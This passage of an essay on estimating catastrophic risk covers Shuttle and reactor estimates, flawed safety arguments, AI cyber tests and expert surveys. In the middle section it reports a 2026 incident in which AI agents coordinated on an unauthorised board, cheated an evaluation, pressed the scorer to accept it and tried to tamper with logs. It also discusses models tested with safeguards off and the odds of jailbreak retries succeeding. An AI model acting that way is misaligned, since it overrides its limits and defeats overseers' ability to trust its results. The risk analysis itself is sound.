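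The study's list of weaknesses was therefore more useful than its total. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a total for a less familiar danger. Reactor engineers could count valve and pump failures, but the National Academies consider even identifying the scenarios a major challenge in applying the same method to nuclear war.

### The Shuttle record

Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk differed by a factor of 1,000, which is far larger than any error the reactor record can reveal in the *Reactor Safety Study*. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could expect to lose only one shuttle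 in about 270 years of daily launches.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, which is about one loss in 68 flights. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000 per flight, it would have been less than one in a million.

A longer list of hazards wouldn't have fixed the managers' estimate. Before Challenger, engineers had already seen hot gas damage the seals in the booster rockets, and before Columbia they had seen foam break off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. NASA knew about both problems but came to accept them, partly because the earlier flights had returned safely. This was a mistake in reasoning, because a seal that burns partway through is evidence of danger even if the crew survives.

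### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can't include the chance that it is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how a reader can allow for this. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the claim that the argument about it is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or not, so

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

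Applying the chain rule to each part gives

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. A safety report supplies only P(*X*|*A*). The reader has to supply the rest.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks a catastrophe is still very unlikely, and gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. The total is

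(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, it would almost certainly be because the report was wrong, not because a sound one-in-a-billion estimate had met with extraordinary bad luck.

The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flawed argument is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Physics papers may contain fewer errors than medical papers, but a safety argument about a new technology may be less reliable than ordinary physics.

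Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and calculations. Each can fail:

- Theory: Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats it from within.
- Model: in 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15.
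- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The correction matters most for very small probabilities. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers argued about the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when something went wrong. According to Wellock, the reactor maker General Electric put it below 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Even someone who was 99.9% sure that General Electric's argument was sound, and would otherwise have put the risk at 1 in 1,000, should have put it at 1 in a million, about 400 million times the company's figure. By giving such a small number, the company was in effect claiming that it never made mistakes. A defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

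If the report had said 10%, the same correction would have made almost no difference. The correction is therefore less useful for arguing about Carlsmith's 5% than about figures such as Mueller's one in 3.5 billion chance that a nuclear terrorist's attempt would succeed.

Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument might be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, in which case readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the argument is sound still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

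### Colliders

Particle colliders are a natural test because physicists have published detailed arguments that the machines won't destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would create a hypothetical substance called strange matter, which would convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

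The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, but anyone able to read it would have to live on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion held even though this argument for it had failed. One case can't establish how often that happens, but it shows that finding a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't establish that there is a danger.

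Two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, answered the fear of black holes at the more powerful Large Hadron Collider with a 2008 analysis that has three layers:

1. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would decay almost at once.
2. If it didn't decay, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge either. Cosmic rays (fast particles from space) would then have been making similar black holes in the Earth for billions of years, and the charge would have stopped some of them here, with no ill effects.
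3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The third layer matters only if the first two fail. If each layer had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a million. The errors aren't quite independent, since the same physicists made all three arguments and could have misunderstood something that affects them all. But the layers rely on different evidence, so together they are much stronger than a single chain of 30 steps.

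Ord and colleagues praise this analysis but don't think it is enough. They suppose that people would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths, and that the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster *if* the argument was flawed were below 0.15%. They consider it "overly bold" to assume that without a substantive argument.

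This argument concerns the right number but assumes too quickly that nobody can defend a low one. Even if all three layers were wrong, a catastrophe would still require the collider to make black holes that stay in the Earth and grow quickly. Physicists have since looked for black holes in the collider's data and found none. The Earth's survival is much weaker evidence, since it would be very likely even if the risk were 0.15%.

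### Igniting the atmosphere

In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, about the risk of setting the atmosphere on fire. In her account, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would have accepted, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Her article is the source of the common claim that the project's scientists calculated the risk and accepted a chance of three in a million.

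The known technical work didn't produce a probability. Edward Teller raised the danger in 1942, and Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't happen. The surviving report, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion. If a bomb heated the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the air would gain energy from fusion and lose energy as radiation. A fire could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the losses would be greater at any temperature, and that the margin was narrowest at temperatures far higher than the bombs then under consideration could produce.

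A margin like this is more informative than a probability alone, because the reader can see from it how large a mistake would have to be to defeat the argument. Castle Bravo yielded about two to four times what its designers had predicted. An error of that size would defeat a safety argument with a margin of 1.5, but not one with a margin of 50. In the formula, *A* should therefore mean that the argument is accurate enough for its purpose, as Ord and colleagues define it, since otherwise a harmless error in the third decimal place would count as a flaw.

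Konopinski and his co-authors recommended more work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. That is a sensible way to report a strong argument that nobody has tested directly. Restating it as a probability of three in a million makes it more precise without adding any information.

### What is left if the argument fails

The hardest number to justify is P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In the earlier example it was 1 in 1,000, and the whole result depends on it. With the same report and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, other values give:

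| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the last row, which fits a lottery, allowing for mistakes does not change the probability. Suppose someone calculates that a ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. There may well be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, perhaps because the draw is rigged. But a rigged draw is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other, so the chance stays at 1 in 10 million. If doubt about an argument were enough to create a minimum probability, every ticket holder could claim a 1 in a million chance or better, and those chances would add up to several expected winners for one prize.

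A reader who loses faith in an argument should go back to what they would have believed without it, which means they again face the problem of choosing a starting probability. It isn't legitimate to substitute a round number such as 1% just because it sounds modest. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes. When asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, Ed says 5%, because he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. In trying to be humble, Ed has assumed that anything he doesn't understand has at least a 1 in 20 chance of happening.

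Ord and colleagues discuss a similar objection. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so their method might seem to forbid dropping pencils. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This is a good answer to the pencil objection, and it leaves plausible stories a legitimate use in explaining why one choice is more dangerous than another. But it doesn't establish how much more dangerous, so a person who fears a collider still needs some reason to put the risk at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a billion.

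### Very high estimates

The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument concludes that building superintelligent AI would be 99% certain to kill everyone. A reader finds it convincing but thinks there is a 30% chance that it is flawed, and would put the risk at 5% if so. The total is

(0.99 × 0.7) + (0.05 × 0.3) ≈ 0.71

or 71%. That is still terrifying, but the chance of survival has risen from 1% to 29%. Anyone who uses possible mistakes to reject a one-in-a-billion estimate of safety has to apply the same doubt to a 99% estimate of doom. An argument about a technology that nobody has built is hardly less likely to contain a mistake than one about particle physics.

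For estimates in between, the correction can go either way. Suppose someone starts from Carlsmith's 5% and gives his argument a 20% chance of being flawed. Their overall estimate falls to 4.2% if they would put the risk at 1% on learning that the argument was flawed, and rises to 8% if they would put it at 20%.

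## Testing the steps against evidence

Some steps in the AI pathways no longer depend on argument alone, because they have happened or researchers have found ways to test them. Suppose a forecaster thinks a pathway has three steps left and gives them probabilities of 40%, 50% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. By the chain rule, the chance of completing the pathway is 4%. If the first step then happens, its probability becomes 100% and the chance of completing the pathway rises to 10%.

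The less likely she thought a step was, the more its occurrence raises the probability of the whole pathway. A step she had put at 90% would have raised it by only a ninth. A safeguard that halves the chance of one step halves the chance of the whole pathway, and one that makes a step impossible rules that pathway out, though others may remain possible.

The 10% is right only if the other two estimates still hold. The forecaster made them assuming the first step had happened, but she couldn't know how it would happen. If that step alarms governments into acting, she might cut the last figure from 20% to 8%, and the total would be back at 4%.

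### A test passed years early

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute's researchers asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The two groups gave similar answers.

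The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The researchers then asked what it would be if, by early 2026, AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median answer rose to 1.5%.

Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's model o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

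A single consistent expert who held both estimates can't have given AI more than a 20% chance of passing by early 2026. The 0.3% is an average over futures in which AI passes by then and futures in which it doesn't. If the chance of passing were above 20%, the 1.5% estimate for the futures in which it passes would be enough to push the average above 0.3%. So o3's result should have surprised the experts and, by their own numbers, raised their estimates to about 1.5%.

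It is harder to say whether the 1.5% still stands. An expert asked to imagine AI matching top virologists may picture a system that is also excellent at everything else a bioweapon requires. After learning that o3 had passed, the same expert might reasonably decide that the test was easier than it looked. But people who underestimated AI's progress on one test by five years or more may also have underestimated its progress on everything else.

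The test is also relevant to only one step of the misuse pathway, the one in which an AI system supplies a skill the attackers lack. It provides no evidence about how many groups want to cause an epidemic or how far a pathogen would spread.

The researchers also asked experts how blocking a step would change the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models proprietary and protected them against users who try to trick them, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk and save at least 850 lives in expectation in 2028. However, nobody has tested the safeguards together against a determined attacker.

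### Success with the defences down

A test rarely reproduces a step exactly, so passing it seldom raises the step's probability to 100%. Suppose a forecaster is 40% confident that some AI system could break into a well-defended company network without human help. How far a test should move her depends on how often a system *without* that ability would get the same result. With invented figures:

| Test result | Chance if the AI has the ability | Chance if it doesn't | Her new estimate |
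|---|---|---|---|
| Success, defences removed | 95% | 60% | 51% |
| Success, defences working | 70% | 5% | 90% |
| Failure, defences removed | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| Failure, defences working | 30% | 95% | 17% |

Success in the easy test raises the probability of the whole pathway by a little over a quarter, and success in the hard test more than doubles it. Failure in the easy test is more reassuring than failure in the hard one, because a system that can't get past weak defences is unlikely to get past strong ones.

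The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test that falls between the two. The institute, a British government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's security design had passed a review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol's failures show that the network wasn't trivially easy to enter.

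But the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence that an AI can find an unplanned route through a carefully designed network, but much weaker evidence that it could do so while people were trying to stop it.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. More runs on Zero Energy would narrow that range but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network.

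On an earlier network, the AI Security Institute also counted how many steps each attack completed. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. If every step were equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean about a 96% chance of completing each one. Raising that chance to 99% would lift the success rate to 72%. A small improvement at every step can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability when people only see whether the attack succeeded.

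In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports how the model did on challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". Since it did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the labels are only a rough guide to what an AI will find difficult.

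An outsider who wants to misuse such a model also has to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying the 12 out of 12 by the remaining 8.5% would be a mistake, because an attacker can try again. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 would do so 83% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because the requests aren't independent and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely.

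Defenders can respond too. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. If organisations do this well, the test will have helped make a later step in the pathway less likely.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a real attack. OpenAI and two independent groups published reports on it in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research had spent a combined six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised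 message board.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents used the board over seven days, although OpenAI ran them in separate environments. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

The break-in hit a real company, so it is better evidence that AI agents can do this kind of damage than a test with the defences removed. It also supports the second step of the superintelligence pathway, that companies will build superintelligence before they know how to align it, because OpenAI hadn't kept these agents within their limits. But the 1,200 agents shared a message board and could influence one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones.

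The evidence for the later steps is much thinner. RAND's team listed four things an AI would need in order to kill everyone:

| Requirement | Evidence from the break-in |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | None. The agents were trying to get a cheat accepted. |
| Control of the relevant physical systems | None. They attacked computers. |
| Human help, and the ability to hide | Partial. They cooperated with one another and tried to alter logs, but investigators still worked out what they had done. |
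| The ability to keep operating after society collapses | None. |

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one we get. How much the incident should change someone's estimate depends on how unexpected it was to them. Someone who had given such an incident a 10% chance of happening by now should multiply their probability for that step by ten, while someone who had thought it nearly certain should hardly change theirs. Two well-informed people can therefore react very differently to the same report without either making a mistake.

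A reader should be more careful about deciding *afterwards* that the incident was a step. People who expect catastrophe will notice the incidents that fit their pathway, and may not realize how many other incidents they would have counted as steps if those had happened instead.

### From a test score to an amount of harm

A list of successes and failures still doesn't give a probability of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain that AI developers mostly measure what their models can do, which is an input to an estimate of risk rather than the estimate itself. Their organisation, SaferAI, has tried to supply the rest. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method in six stages:

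1. Choose a scenario by specifying who attacks, whom they attack and how.
2. Divide it into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the harm from a successful attack.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI, from records and case studies.
4. Pick tests of AI ability that are relevant to each quantity.
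5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if a given task were the hardest one the AI could solve. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between.
6. Have a computer draw values from those ranges many thousands of times and multiply them, which produces a range for the total harm.

The third stage depends on reviewers noticing bad numbers. To test this, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and a subject with plenty of records.

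In a companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files, and often steal them too, and then demand payment. For attacks by small gangs on small and medium-sized companies, the estimate without AI is

10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

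The 6.4% is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, from getting into the network to locking the files. Most of the $0.8 million is the cost of recovery, because only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. Murray and colleagues could also check their result against outside data, which nobody can do for an estimate of extinction risk. Their assumptions imply that all such criminals together collect about $600 million a year in ransoms, and a published estimate for 2024 was $813 million.

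They then estimated the annual harm if every attacker had full use of AI:

| AI available to the gangs | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every task in the chosen tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely value for late 2025 is almost the same as the figure without AI, but the average rose, so AI may still have made a difference. The range is so lopsided that its average is far above its most likely value. The high figure is about 200 times the low one, which fairly reflects how little anyone knew.

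The published ranges in this table come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented specialists. Nine human experts also estimated this scenario, and they expected AI to increase the harm much more, in places by over ten times as much. The human estimates had flaws too, since one expert's figure for a quantity with AI was a third of the figure without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

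Each round of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert. This is clearly the right choice, because it avoids the mistake that lowered the average in the simulation of Carlsmith's premises.

### What the modellers haven't solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list the difficulties that remain. The first is that steps can share a cause. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, yet most current models treat the steps as independent. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Estimating every relationship could add more uncertainty than it removes, so a shorter model may be more reliable than a detailed one.

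Most models also describe a single moment, although real attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. Murray and colleagues left out new defences and the chance that an AI's safeguards would hold, which raises their estimate. They also left out some attacks, which lowers it.

Workshop participants thought many models give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. As with Hellman's and Carlsmith's lower bounds, one inflated input could push the estimate above the true risk. A partial model can still show which safeguard helps most, but it can't show that a system is safe.

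Test scores are also hard to translate into the quantities in a risk model. Researchers design most tests to compare AI systems under controlled conditions, and no formula converts a score into the chance that a gang will succeed against a company that fights back, so experts rely on judgement. Murray and colleagues used a set of hacking puzzles to estimate the outcome of ransom negotiations because they had nothing better.

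The hardest problem is checking the result. Insurers can compare their flood models with actual floods, but the catastrophes these models cover haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by giving some novices an AI system, giving others none, and comparing how each group does. That would properly test one link, but even this will get harder, because once every criminal uses AI, nobody will be able to observe what crime would look like without it.

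Participants disagreed on how often to update a model, but most preferred to update it after a change, such as the release of a much more capable AI or the failure of an assumption, rather than only at fixed dates. The Zero Energy result would surely count as such a change.

### Deciding in advance what to watch for

It helps to know beforehand which evidence would change an estimate most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to identify that evidence for the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a set of questions about earlier events, arranged so that each answer changes the estimate of the final outcome. To build one, they asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters, to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 questions precise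 enough to settle.

A useful question needs an event that is reasonably likely *and* would make a large difference. Take a forecaster who puts extinction at 2% and considers three invented events:

| Event's chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1% | 1.8 points |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.9% | 0.18 points |
| 50% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.1 points |

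The second event is by far the most dramatic, but waiting for it would teach her little because it almost certainly won't happen. In each row, the probability-weighted average of the two possible estimates is the 2% she started with. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a frightening incident must therefore lower it, at least slightly, if the deadline passes without one.

Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of the questions. The new questions about events due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet with an ineffective response. The second most informative was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. A question about whether a computer would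 pass a well-known version of the Turing test, in which it must convince judges it is human, was far less informative.

The best question scored only 6.3% of what a perfectly informative one would, so no single early event would come close to settling the matter for the superforecasters. There were only eight of them, all fairly sceptical about extinction, while the experts were all highly concerned. The experts found questions about whether anyone had managed to align an advanced AI more informative than the superforecasters did. A warning sign that would persuade one group might therefore barely change the other's view.

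The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face bears on one of the more informative questions, which is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI that has shown power-seeking behaviour. The question lists hacking as an example, and the incident certainly involved hacking. Whether it counts depends on whether OpenAI's response amounted to disabling an AI, and on the question's $5 million cost threshold. People can argue about these narrow points with evidence, and the forecasters had already said how much a yes would change their estimates.

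## Asking experts, forecasters and AI systems for a number

Nobody can yet test every step of a pathway to catastrophe, so researchers often ask people to estimate the whole risk at once. Since 2022 they have asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and in September 2026 they began publishing AI systems' answers. Estimates of the risk from AI range from less than 0.1% to more than 20%, partly because researchers asked about different outcomes and deadlines.

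### Two early attempts to reach agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various dangers to humanity and earned money for persuading one another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

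After four months of discussion, the two sides disagreed about as much as before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This pattern fits that explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that most of the danger is further off.

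The experts weren't representative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the institute's announcement suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, the 3% may overstate how worried a typical expert was.

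In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks discussing how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. The institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

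Eighty hours of reading and debate had about the same effect on the sceptics as one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. They would have needed a ratio of about 250 to get from 0.10% to the other group's 20%. The arguments themselves may have had even less effect, because many participants said their estimates had changed for other reasons.

The project did narrow down what the two groups disagreed about. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances (40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics) that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics tended to doubt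 that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use for forecasting, and said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more.

### Newer estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 AI experts, who answered anonymously over several rounds and saw one another's reasons before revising their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That average fell to about 12% when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions.

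These figures, which sound far worse than the tournament's, use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. An event could qualify by causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded this), or comparable damage to something like democracy.

Combining the 18 figures as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. One AI-assisted bioweapon could count under several of them. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 categories overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer it.

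The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of its May and June 2026 survey, which asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI remained only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%. If AI could by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median expert put it at 1%. As in the institute's study of epidemics, the answers depended heavily on how capable people assumed AI would be.

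The panel's members spent much less time on each answer than the 2023 group did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 44 minutes per survey for the first three surveys, each of which had several questions.

On 10 September 2026 the institute asked four AI models similar questions, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, for its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford described. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe as 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The four answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

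| Who answered | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | – | – | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | – | – | 0.12% |
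| Delphi experts, 2025 | AI with dangerous capabilities causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 21.5% | – | – |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, assuming slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, assuming rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 1% | 5% | 10% |
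| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | – | 62% | – |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | – | 70% | – |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Delphi figure is a mean and the rest are medians, so a few very high answers could have pulled it up.

Much of the variation comes from the size of the outcome. The panel's experts gave a 62% probability to an event with 50 deaths by 2050, and 2% to one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year. Superforecasters thought the smaller event even more likely than the experts did, so they are very unlikely to believe that AI is harmless.

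The estimates also depend on the deadline. The AI models' estimate for a catastrophe within 12 months is 0.01%, so nearly all of their 0.47% probability falls between September 2027 and the end of 2030.

Hubinger's estimate is far above the panel's. He put the chance that everyone would die within a decade at more than 10%, while the panel's median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gave a 5% chance of a much smaller catastrophe by 2050.

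The panel's figures also give a rough idea of how much the estimate depends on the speed of AI progress. Suppose one person held all the median views, which were 1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid, and 2% overall by 2050. If that person thought these were the only two possibilities, they would have to give rapid progress a 25% chance. Becoming certain of rapid progress would raise their overall estimate from 2% to 5%.

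### Why skill may not carry over to rare events

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years. They can't get such quick feedback on a forecast for 2100. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because it takes so long to learn who was right and early events that would give a clue are hard to find.

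A good forecasting record can hide poor judgment about rare disasters. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to defenders of superforecasting, points out that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable to the extreme events of 2008. A fund can look successful for years by collecting small payments to insure others against a crash, until the crash comes. Similarly, a forecaster who gives every rare disaster a probability close to zero will usually be right.

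Ordinary scoring does little to correct this. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.01%, and one forecaster says 0.01% while another says 1%:

| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the catastrophe happens | Average score |
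|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.000100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.000198 |

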